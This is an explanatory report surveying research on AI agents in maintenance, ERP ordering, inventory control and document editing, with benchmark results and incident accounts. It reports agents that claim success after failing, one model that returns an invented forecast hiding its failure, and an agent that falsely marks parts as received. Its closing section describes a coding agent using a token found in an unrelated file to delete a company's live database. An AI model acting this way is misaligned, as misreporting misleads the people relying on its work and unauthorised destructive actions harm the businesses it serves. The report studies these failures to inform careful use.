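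Good results on familiar questions also did not reliably predict good results on new ones. Patel and colleagues found no correlation between public and hidden scores among the 13 entries that competed on carrying out plans. The leader on the public questions fell from 8 correct answers out of 11 to 5 on the hidden ones, while two teams rose from 5 to 7. Chance accounts for some of this, because there were so few entries and questions. But a company that watches a vendor's agent handle a dozen prepared requests has similarly limited evidence of how it will handle new ones.

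### How far newer models have moved

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reported in May that GPT-4.1 still led the published AssetOpsBench ranking at about 65%. That score is out of date, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. The paper's breakdown of failures is more useful than the ranking. The failures cluster in tasks that require counting across many documents, combining several sources, or following connections between machines that the records do not state explicitly.

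Models' test scores can improve quickly, as they have on office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a test of 690 simulated workplace tasks. In March 2024, the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and caused unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and caused harm in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks.

Today's best models would very likely score above 65% on the maintenance scenarios too. It is less clear how much of the office result would carry over to a plant with uncoded work orders and sensors with unfamiliar names, because part of the difficulty comes from the data.

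When Patel and colleagues tried their method on other equipment, the results depended heavily on the data. A domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct on 42 scenarios from a live IBM system, but agents completed only 26.7% of 15 scenarios about compressor faults in metro trains.

### An agent in daily use

IBM's CodeReAct is the best documented maintenance agent in use. It works at a data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, and IBM has built it into Maximo. Most of the agents described so far fill in the fields of a ready-made tool, whereas CodeReAct's model writes a short Python program at each step, runs it and reads the output. This lets it combine analyses in ways that no programmer prepared, but any of those programs may contain a bug.

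Zhou and colleagues tested language models on 36 maintenance requests, such as finding all of Chiller 9's repairs in 2017 and grouping those within two weeks of each other. On the first attempt, an 8-billion-parameter Granite model completed 72% of the requests and the larger Mistral Large completed 56%. Most failures were programming errors: broken syntax, missing variables, or loops in which the agent repeated the same faulty step. Such errors stop the program, so the software can send them back to the model for another attempt. Several rounds of this feedback improved completion by up to 20%.

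Two of Granite's ten failures were less obvious. In one, the agent filtered the alerts wrongly and missed the important ones. In the other, it found no relevant data for recommending a work order. Code that filters wrongly can still finish running, so there may be no error to feed back to the model.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the ready-made analysis functions, so Mistral Large had to write the analysis itself. It could still filter and summarise work orders, but it failed to complete the task when asked to predict future ones. When the researchers added detailed instructions on which statistical method to use, the model returned an invented prediction, which hid the failure.

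The 72% also warrants some caution because the 36 requests appear to be largely the same as the 36 work-order scenarios in AssetOpsBench, where a closely related Granite model solved two. The numbering matches (request 24 in one is scenario 424 in the other), and AssetOpsBench's own work-order specialist uses CodeReAct.

Differences in the small model's role and in the scoring probably explain most of the gap. In AssetOpsBench, the small model also had to act as supervisor and pass the task on correctly. For CodeReAct, a model reviewed each run, and the researchers then checked that the agent had called the right functions with the right inputs. In AssetOpsBench, the judge compared the response with an expert's description of the correct one. The 72% is therefore better evidence of how often the agent followed a sensible procedure than of how often an engineer would have accepted the answer.

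CodeReAct's forecasts look no better than always guessing the most common type of job. Zhou and Patel had it predict the next type of work order from the order in which jobs had usually followed one another over the previous two years. Its top prediction was right 29.4% of the time for Chiller 9 and 65.4% for Chiller 13. The most common type of job made up 30.4% of the work orders for Chiller 9 and 68.3% for Chiller 13, so if those shares held over the test period, guessing that type every time would have done about as well. The weakness is in the statistical method, and the language model only passes on the result, but a user who reads "the next job will probably be routine maintenance" can't see that the method is weak.

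At Poughkeepsie, CodeReAct sends its recommended work orders to the maintenance system, where a person reviews and approves them. Zhou and colleagues concluded that critical work orders still needed this oversight. They also found that engineers valued readable results and checkable logs as much as they valued accuracy.

The site's engineers reported that the agent made diagnosis 25 to 40% faster and reduced unplanned stoppages. The paper gives no timings, number of diagnoses or comparison with similar sites that did not use the agent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Software that gathers alerts, sensor readings and old work orders in one place quite plausibly saves an engineer time. The people involved at the site called the early gains promising, but asked for long-term validation and a comparison with simpler tools.

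## How do models fail at ordering, inventory and planning?

A person who doubts a recommended work order can look at the machine. An order for 90 pump seals is harder to judge, because the right number depends on prices, delivery times, other orders and unknown future demand.

Language models do three jobs in this area. Some carry out transactions in an ERP system, such as entering customer orders and buying parts. Some turn a planner's question into a mathematical problem that other software solves. Others decide how much to order.

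### Orders that look complete

ERP-Bench, which Rana and Ivanov (2026) presented in *Anchor* in May, tests agents on 300 order, stock and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, an open-source ERP system. Ten people with years of experience in running or installing ERP systems described the rules for such work, which the researchers wrote as mathematical constraints. A solver, a program that searches for the best solution within such constraints, then found the best possible result for each task. When an agent finishes, ordinary code runs about 84 checks on the database, and the agent's own account of its work doesn't affect the score.

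One of the easy tasks shows how a sensible order can be wrong. Four customers want 32 sound-absorbing panels between them, within six to eight days. The warehouse holds 27, so the company is five short. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and the company requires a margin of at least 28.7% on any that it buys in. It has four offers:

| Delivery time | Smallest order | Price each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
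| 3 days | 3 | $380.63 | Margin of only 14% |
| 6 days | 11 | $278.72 | Meets every rule |
| 12 days | 9 | $253.30 | Too late |
| 18 days | 18 | $143.53 | Too late |

The smallest order that works is for eleven panels, six more than the customers want, and costs $3,066. The more obvious order, five panels with three-day delivery, covers the shortage exactly, arrives early and costs $1,903, but it breaks the margin rule. A user who saw the two side by side would probably approve the five-panel order by mistake.

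Rana and Ivanov had each model attempt every task five times, through either Odoo's API or its web interface. For full marks, an agent had to meet every constraint, find the best plan (usually the cheapest) and link its purchases to the customer orders they served.

| Model | API: every constraint met | API: full marks | Web pages: every constraint met | Web pages: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
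| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 36.5% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 30.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 27.6% | 40.1% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 8.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The study's headline averages are lower, with agents meeting every constraint in 25.9% of attempts and getting full marks in 17.4%. These averages include the weakest models and the runs in which agents had to click through web pages or control a mouse from screenshots. The API results are a better guide to the products that Oracle and IBM sell, which also work through APIs. Later models may well do better, as they did on simulated office tasks.

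Across all models and interfaces, agents met every constraint in 41.5% of attempts at easy tasks and 11.4% of attempts at hard ones. Results also varied between attempts at the same task. With the pass mark set slightly below full marks, GPT-5.5 passed 73% of the tasks at least once in five attempts through the API, but it passed only 43.4% of single attempts. A user normally gets one attempt and can't tell whether it succeeded.

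Broken constraints were a bigger problem than overspending. When agents met every constraint, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for closeness to the best plan. Still, in about 23% of its API attempts, GPT-5.5 met every constraint but missed full marks. An order that meets every constraint but costs too much is especially hard for a user to notice.

Bad timing was the most common error, appearing in 68.9% of the failed API attempts that the researchers analysed. Purchases or finished goods would arrive after the customer's deadline, or production would start before its parts arrived. The agent broke a purchasing rule in 42.8% of the failed attempts, for example by ordering less than a supplier's minimum. The customer's order itself, which is the part a user is most likely to look at, was wrong in only 13.1%.

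In one failed run, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that the factory had to make 64 more units. It scheduled production for the start of the period and then used the API to mark the parts as received before the suppliers could have delivered them. In a real company, the stock record would list parts that were not on the shelf.

GPT-5.5 sometimes identified a problem and went ahead anyway. In one run using the web pages, it noted that a supplier would deliver too late, then entered an order with that supplier. In another run, it worked out that existing stock covered the only customer order it should accept, but still created a purchase order, reasoning that "being explicit is important".

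The instructions in ERP-Bench state goals and rules more explicitly than many workplace requests do. An agent told only to "get the panels sorted for next week" has to discover the margin rule itself.

### Why the agent reports success

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, April 2026), an earlier study of Odoo, suggests why agents don't notice such mistakes. In the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and ran programs to work with a fictional company's records. On ten easy tasks, such as entering a customer's order or picking the cheapest supplier, Claude reliably scored above 80%. Performance broke down as the researchers added decisions and constraints, with at least five of each in the hardest tasks.

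One task required the agent to buy only from American suppliers. The database has a field for each supplier's country, but the agent's program instead counted a supplier as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. The program ran without an error and produced a list of suppliers, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

In another task, an agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It assumed that damaged boards were in a fridge, searched for a location called "fridge" and found nothing. It concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the main warehouse with all the others.

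Like many of the maintenance agents, these agents almost always reported success, even when they had failed. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that agents get. Odoo returns an error if a program misspells a field name, but it accepts an order that breaks a purchasing policy written only in the instructions. Models also get much of their practice on programming tasks, where code that runs and passes its tests usually does what was asked, whereas a purchase order can go through without errors and still be sent to the wrong supplier.

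### Running a simulated company

Decisions in a real business also affect one another. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate work from ERP-Bench, had six models each run a simulated cereal manufacturer for six rounds of 30 days. The models set prices, production, purchases, marketing and finance for 12 products. They faced the same 100 problems twice, first against competitors that followed fixed rules and then against one another.

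Which model did best depended on what it competed against. Against the fixed rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first with an average final company value of 252 million, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 169 million. When the models competed with one another, Gemini came first with 264 million and DeepSeek second with 235 million. The same model won both versions of a problem in 21 of 100 cases, and picking one of the six models at random would match in about 17.

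Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because each model played each version only once. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which also had language models run companies in a supply chain, found that results varied enough between reruns to reverse conclusions about which model was better.

The final values also don't show how often the simulator changed the models' decisions. It skipped requested production runs 3,761 times, usually because the factory lacked the capacity or materials. In 275 cases, the model's answer was missing or unreadable, and the simulator substituted a default decision. Zhang and colleagues caution that a skipped run may only reflect an ambitious plan in a small factory. But it could affect a user in much the same way as an ignored filter. If an agent describes the plan it submitted after the software has dropped part of it, the description will match the plan but include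 production that never happened.

### Letting a solver do the arithmetic

In the supply chain for its cloud data centres, Microsoft uses a solver to decide which servers go to which data centre and when. Planners used to ask engineers to explain these plans or work out the effect of a change, and an answer could take days. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model translates the planner's question into code, the solver does the calculation, and the language model puts the result into words.

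A planning problem for a solver has three parts: the decisions to make, the constraints on them, and a quantity to minimise or maximise. For example, suppose a shop needs 100 units. Factory G can supply them for $3 each and factory F for $5 each, so the current plan takes all 100 from G for $300. A planner asks how much more it would cost to supply the shop only from F.

The language model adds one constraint, that G sends this shop nothing, and the solver recalculates. If F can spare 100 units, the new cost is $500 and the answer is $200. If F can spare only 80, the solver reports that no plan meets the shop's demand. The company's engineers have already put F's capacity into the problem, so the language model doesn't need that information.

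Now suppose the language model writes the whole problem from the planner's description and leaves out F's capacity. The solver returns a plan that costs $500 and labels it optimal. The plan is optimal for the problem the solver received, but the factory can't carry it out.

A missing constraint is hard to detect from the answer. Every plan that the full set of constraints allows is still allowed without it, so the lowest cost either stays the same or falls. A planner comparing the correct and faulty versions by cost would often prefer the faulty one and would otherwise see no difference.

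Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported that they lacked tools to validate a complete planning problem written by a language model. In their experience, the models of the time could write simple problems but could not reliably write those of a real industrial supply chain. Models have improved a lot since then, but checking remains difficult. A solver can prove that a plan is the best one for the stated problem, but not that the problem correctly describes the company. *OptiRepair* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty supply-chain planning problems, therefore uses a solver to verify each repair and separately scores whether the result makes operational sense.

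Adding one constraint is safer but can still go wrong. Microsoft's system, which used GPT-4, was right about 90% of the time. In the other cases, a planner might get a precise answer to a slightly different question, such as the cost of closing the wrong warehouse for a week. Some questions are also ambiguous. "Can we utilize factory F better?" could mean lower costs, higher output or a steadier workload, and each leads to a different plan. Microsoft reduced the risk by starting with the most common types of question and showing planners which types the system supports.

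Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that the system cut the time planners spent investigating the solver's plans by about 23%. A second tool explains monthly changes in demand for servers, a job that used to take about a week and now takes minutes. The chapter also describes a car manufacturer that used language models to search thousands of supplier contracts and saved millions of dollars by finding volume discounts its buyers had not been claiming. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the chapter doesn't explain how they measured the time saved.

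### Choosing one order quantity

A language model can also choose the order quantity directly. The simplest version of this decision is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. The seller wastes money on any unsold copies and loses sales if the papers run out.

Suppose that demand for a part is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each missing unit costs 9 and each surplus unit costs 1. If the company orders q units, there is a q/100 chance that demand falls below q, and the surplus is then q/2 on average. The expected surplus, meaning the average over many such orders, is therefore q²/200. By the same reasoning, the expected shortage is (100 − q)²/200. The expected cost is:

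q²/200 + 9 × (100 − q)²/200

| Order | Expected surplus | Expected shortage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 60 | 18 | 8 | 90 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The best order is 90. Another unit is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, times 9, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times 1. The two are equal when the order has a 9/(9 + 1) = 90% chance of covering demand. Operations researchers call this ratio the critical fractile.

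An order of 60 costs twice as much as an order of 90, though it looks moderate. Even ordering 100, the most anyone could need, costs little more than the best order.

A user would have trouble spotting this mistake. An agent that orders 60 units can truthfully explain that average demand is 50 and that the ten extra units provide a safety margin. To catch the mistake, the user would have to know the two costs and do the calculation.

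Experience can even mislead the user. An order of 60 costs less than an order of 90 whenever demand is below 63, which is 63% of the time. In most of those cases it saves 30. The other 37% of the time it costs more, by up to 270. A user who looks back after a single order will therefore usually conclude that 60 was the better choice. The costs may also appear in different places, with surplus seals on a shelf where anyone can count them and the cost of a missing seal appearing as lost production.

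### Do models choose the moderate number?

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, on how many units to order of a product that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 units when the product cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9, because at the higher cost each unsold unit lost more and each sale earned less.

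| Decision-maker | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |

The best order was 150 units smaller at a cost of 9 than at a cost of 3, but GPT-4's order was only 7 units smaller. This did little harm at a cost of 3, where GPT-4's order of 182 has an expected profit of about 979 francs a round, compared with 1,017 for the best order. At a cost of 9, its order of 175 has an expected loss of about 84 francs a round, whereas the best order, 75, earns about 114. The people also ordered too much at that cost, but their order of 134 still has an expected profit of about 46 francs.

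Liu and colleagues found that the bias persisted even when they included the formula for the best order quantity in the instructions. *AIM-Bench* (2025) also found significant ordering biases in most of the models it tested. All of these models are now old, and a current model would very likely apply the formula correctly to a textbook newsvendor question. In daily use, though, users don't say that they are asking a newsvendor question, and they may not give the cost of a shortage.

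A more recent experiment suggests that models are still insensitive to costs. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on managing stock over many periods in 1,320 simulated cases, some based on sales data from the clothing chain H&M. In some cases, a missed sale cost as much as holding an unsold unit for one period. In others, it cost 19 times as much, so the agent should have held far more stock.

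Gemini 3 Flash hardly adjusted its ordering to the cost of shortages. It had stock left over in 73.6% of periods when shortages were cheap and 76.4% when they were expensive. With a standard ordering formula, the share rose from 47.0% to 59.7%. Delivery delays keep any method from matching the ideal percentages exactly, so the size of the change matters more than the level. If a company tells such an agent that running out of a part would stop the whole plant, the agent may order almost the same amount as before.

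### A good explanation for a bad order

Many products show the agent's reasons next to its recommendation, and users who can't check the recommendation may judge it by those reasons. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested how reliably a correct explanation leads to a good order. Four models each managed stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affected the figures the models saw. Each week, the model had to write an explanation of what was happening and then place an order.

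All four models correctly named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began or soon after. The researchers then scored the costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that orders up to the same stock target every week and ignores all warnings, and 1 matches a program that applies careful statistics to the same information. That program also had the true probabilities of each problem, which the models did not, so a score of 1 is hard to reach.

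GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23, so on average both did worse than the rule that ignored every warning, although they had identified the problems slightly faster than the other two models.

In one run, Claude correctly identified congestion at the port. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though the same congestion was delaying them. The run ended with four weeks without stock, each costing between $660 and $823. The statistical program, meanwhile, kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared.

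DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. A user who read either explanation would have found a correct diagnosis and a plausible reason for the order.

Each model played each of the 50 scenarios only once, so results for single scenarios are uncertain. But the gaps between the models' average scores are probably too large to be due to chance.

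### When the same agent orders every week

Errors in ordering can spread from one company to the next. The beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next, deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in the factory's orders, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. One cause is that players overlook stock they have ordered but not yet received. According to research cited in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), language models do this too. In the port example, Claude made the opposite error by counting on deliveries that were stuck.

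In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in the 25-week game with copies of the same model. They ran the game 30 times per model with identical customer demand.

| Model | Average total cost | Cost of the worst run | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
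| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 students, and Qwen's were 77% lower. These percentages imply that the student teams' costs averaged roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than a typical student team's, while Qwen's worst run still cost much less.

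Customers bought the same amounts in every run, so all the variation between runs came from the models. It grew over the weeks and along the chain, from small differences in the retailer's orders to large ones in the factory's, because each small difference changed the stock and orders that the next decision depended on. A manager who watched one good run could easily overestimate how safe the arrangement was.

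Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or 100 answers each week and used the most common one. This didn't reduce the variation, so they concluded that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, which averaging out random noise could not provide. A simple budget that blocked any order the agent couldn't afford worked better. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by stopping panic orders after a shortage. Additional training on the game also made the agents more reliable.

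### Combining models with formulas

A formula orders consistently but can't detect that circumstances have changed. Baek and colleagues tested the standard formula against Gemini 3 Flash, scoring each by its profit as a share of what perfect foresight would bring. When demand followed a steady random pattern, the formula scored 0.802 and Gemini scored 0.653. When delivery times varied and a quarter of all orders never arrived, the formula scored 0.154 and Gemini scored 0.353. The formula kept counting the lost orders as stock on the way, whereas Gemini could infer that they weren't coming.

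Across all 1,320 cases, the formula scored 0.445 and Gemini 0.494. The best result, 0.538, came from letting Gemini change the formula's recommendation. In a classroom experiment with 69 volunteers, people who saw the formula's recommendation, the model's order and its reasons scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model and formula without a person. The volunteers could see the costs, the stock and charts of past demand, which is far more information than a one-line reply provides.

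The advantage over the formula depends on the model. On the same benchmark, *SabreAgent* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini scores 0.460 when it orders alone, barely above the formula.

Another option is to have the language model write the ordering rule once and let ordinary code apply it. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rule that estimates how much stock will be left when the next delivery arrives, orders enough to reach a target, and adjusts for uncertainty. Such a rule always gives the same order for the same figures, so it avoids the variation seen in the beer game. A company can also test the rule on several years of past demand before using it to place orders. The rule can still contain the wrong target or shortage cost, but an analyst can find that mistake in one place without reading a year of weekly explanations.

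## How do errors build up in company records and cause damage?

In the pump example, an agent ordered 400 seals for a plant that needed 60. Every later record of this order can be accurate. The supplier ships 400 seals, the storekeeper counts 400 on arrival, and the purchase history shows that the plant bought 400. A year later, another agent uses that history to estimate how many seals the plant needs, treats the 400 as demand, and recommends keeping far more seals in stock.

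The planner could have fixed the mistake by cancelling one purchase order on the day it was placed. A year later, someone has to correct the stock target, the budget and anything else that used the same figure, and nothing in the records shows that the errors came from a faulty search.

A false record can lead to further errors. If an agent mistakenly closes the work order for a pump that is still leaking, the pump disappears from the list of open jobs. An agent that later plans a shutdown from that list will leave the pump out, even if it makes no mistakes of its own.

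### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an agent does a job with 20 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 18% of such jobs would therefore contain at least one error.

| Each step is right | All 20 steps are right | All 100 steps are right |
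|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% of the time | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% of the time | 98% | 90% |

To complete 99% of 20-step jobs without an error, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

In company software, errors in different steps often have the same cause. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier's number once and uses it in 20 orders. If the lookup is right 99% of the time, all 20 orders are right 99% of the time, compared with 82% if each order had an independent 1% chance of error. But in the other 1% of cases, all 20 orders go to the wrong supplier, so the average number of wrong orders per job is 0.2 either way. Shared mistakes are easier to find, though, because a person can see the wrong supplier by opening any one of the 20 orders. With independent mistakes, a person who opens one correct order can't tell whether the other 19 are right.

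One mistake can also lead to others, as with the shutdown plan. If the 99% describes steps that start from correct data, 82% of jobs still finish without errors, because no step in those jobs passes bad data to a later one. But the other 18% may end with many wrong records instead of one.

Later steps sometimes correct earlier errors, so the final records can be more accurate than calculated. For example, a supplier might phone to query an order for 400 seals.

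### Twenty edits to one document

Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how damage builds up when a language model repeatedly edits the same document, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026). They tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography.

An edited document normally has no answer key, so the researchers used pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the original, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any change in meaning counts as damage. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and compared the document with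 the original after each round trip.

Ordinary code made the comparison, using different rules for each domain. In a recipe, for example, changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg" does not lower the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it sharply.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
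| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 |

The top three models, which were among the best at the time, lost an average of 25 points out of 100, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50 points. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as 25% of the content, but the score is weighted, so one wrong quantity can count for more than its share of the text. The model with the lowest score in the table was gpt-oss-120b, which Maximo supports.

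These results also show that real errors can be far from independent. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the score in the first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion in every round trip, its final score would have been about 56, but it was 71.5.

One reason is that the damage was concentrated in some documents. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip. GPT-5.4 had one in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If failures had continued independently at that rate, about 78% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55.2% did. The test also repeated edits, since most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, and a model that has handled an edit well once will probably do so again.

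Critical failures accounted for 80.9% of GPT-5.4's total loss. In about three quarters of the runs with a critical failure, none occurred in the first round trip of two edits. A user who carefully checks an agent's first two edits and stops after finding nothing wrong would therefore miss most of these failures.

Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, and the strongest ones mostly by changing it. A planner might notice that a list of 60 jobs has shrunk to 52, but counting the jobs won't reveal that one has the wrong pump number.

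GPT-5.4 damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on the shortest documents and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Removing unrelated files from the model's input raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, its score fell to 58.7 and was still falling.

The models did best on Python code, where 17 of the 19 finished with almost no damage. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard for readiness, a score of 98, in only 11 of the 52 domains. Splitting, merging and classifying were harder than changing a few words in one place.

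In the main test, the models had to write out the whole document at every edit, which gave them many chances to damage parts they had no reason to touch. An agent that changes one field through a maintenance system's API can't accidentally rewrite the rest of the database, so the test is a better guide to agents that edit spreadsheets, job plans or price lists. Four models also took the test with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse. GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them. The models often still wrote out files themselves instead of using code to make a small change.

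### Would today's systems do better?

In a later clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It did not measure whether users got their work done or were satisfied, and its simple tools do not represent products built for a particular job. They say such products can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialised tools. This is plausible, but the note contains no measurements to support it, and Microsoft sells such products.

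*EditPPT* (2026) offers some evidence from slide editing. A single agent with all 37 editing tools changed 98 slides that it should have left alone. When a dispatcher passed the work to five specialist agents using the same model, they changed 9 such slides. Most of the unwanted changes came from requests to edit every slide that met some condition, which resemble a request to order a seal for every overdue pump. Checking the slides after each edit and retrying failed edits raised the success rate by a further 3.3 percentage points.

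No one seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with newer models. The closest substitute is *AVCodeEdit* (2026), in which GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller Chinese models edited audio and video projects through code. After three rounds of changes, 88% to 92% of the features that were right at the start were still right. The task is very different from keeping company records, but the result suggests that repeated editing still causes some damage.

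The newest models make few mistakes on single tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the leading models scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. If 98% were the chance of getting a whole task right and the tasks were independent, an agent would complete 20 in a row correctly about 67% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the score counts points within tasks.

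The errors that remain tend to be hard to notice. In *WordEval* (2026), which tests editing of Word documents, Claude Opus 5 failed 83 cases. In 59 of those, it produced a valid file with the wrong content. It never produced a file that Word couldn't open.

Newer models can also create more unwanted records. According to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, GPT-5.6 repeated identical tool calls more often than its predecessor, and the share of cases in which it created extra records was 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher. In a purchasing system, a repeated call could place a second order for the same seals. Toloka sells AI testing services and ran this test itself, so the figures need outside confirmation.

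### Eight weeks of silent errors in one running system

Experiments can't show how long an error survives in daily use, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records this for a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. About 40 scheduled jobs collect information, pass it through language models and send summaries to Wu's phone. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation, and sorted them by how the error stayed hidden.

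| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1 | Unusual characters crashed a monitoring program, which stayed down for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota reached Wu only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
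| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

The news analysis shows how an error becomes the input for a later step. A malformed character cut short a request to a language model, and the server rejected it with code 400. The program saved the error message where the next step expected a summary of Wu's notes. That step asked a language model to find common themes in the summaries, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. The system then sent the analysis to Wu in a routine digest.

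In another incident, a tool for making bulk changes put the same programming mistake into eight scheduled jobs. All eight then skipped a new validation step, and every test still passed. Wu had fixed the same mistake elsewhere two days earlier.

The backups kept failing for so long partly because the operating system also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate. These tools returned nothing, and Wu's records listed empty results as normal.

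Wu estimates that a person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, typically after noticing that a digest looked shallow or a message never came. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would. Wu notes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Failures were also easier to find because Wu received whole digests rather than one-line replies.

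The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, although they could have given a partial early warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each incident and judged that these would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

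Neither percentage measures how well tests work in general. The 15 silent incidents exclude any problem that the tests caught straight away, so a prevention rate near zero was almost inevitable. The 87% is a judgement about future repeats, made by the person who wrote the checks. Wu also deliberately broke the system to see if the checks would respond, which gives the 87% some firmer support. One of these trials revealed that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

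The numbers in the five classes are also less certain than they look. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, investigated the incidents and also chose the classes, and no outsider repeated the sorting. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which draws on another operator's log of 147 incidents, gives no breakdown by category because labels added afterwards by the people who diagnosed the incidents would mostly reflect how those people chose to label them.

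### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle assignments. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, PocketOS's own coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, and no attacker was involved.

The agent had permission to delete the data, although nobody had meant to give it that permission. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explains that the company had created an access token, a kind of password for programs, to manage its web addresses. The token also gave full control of the company's account with Railway, which hosted the database. Crane blames Railway for giving no warning and for not offering more limited tokens. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to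 nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that more limited tokens did exist but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found mismatched login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, found the token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request to Railway's API. Crane says this took nine seconds. A user who deleted the volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately.

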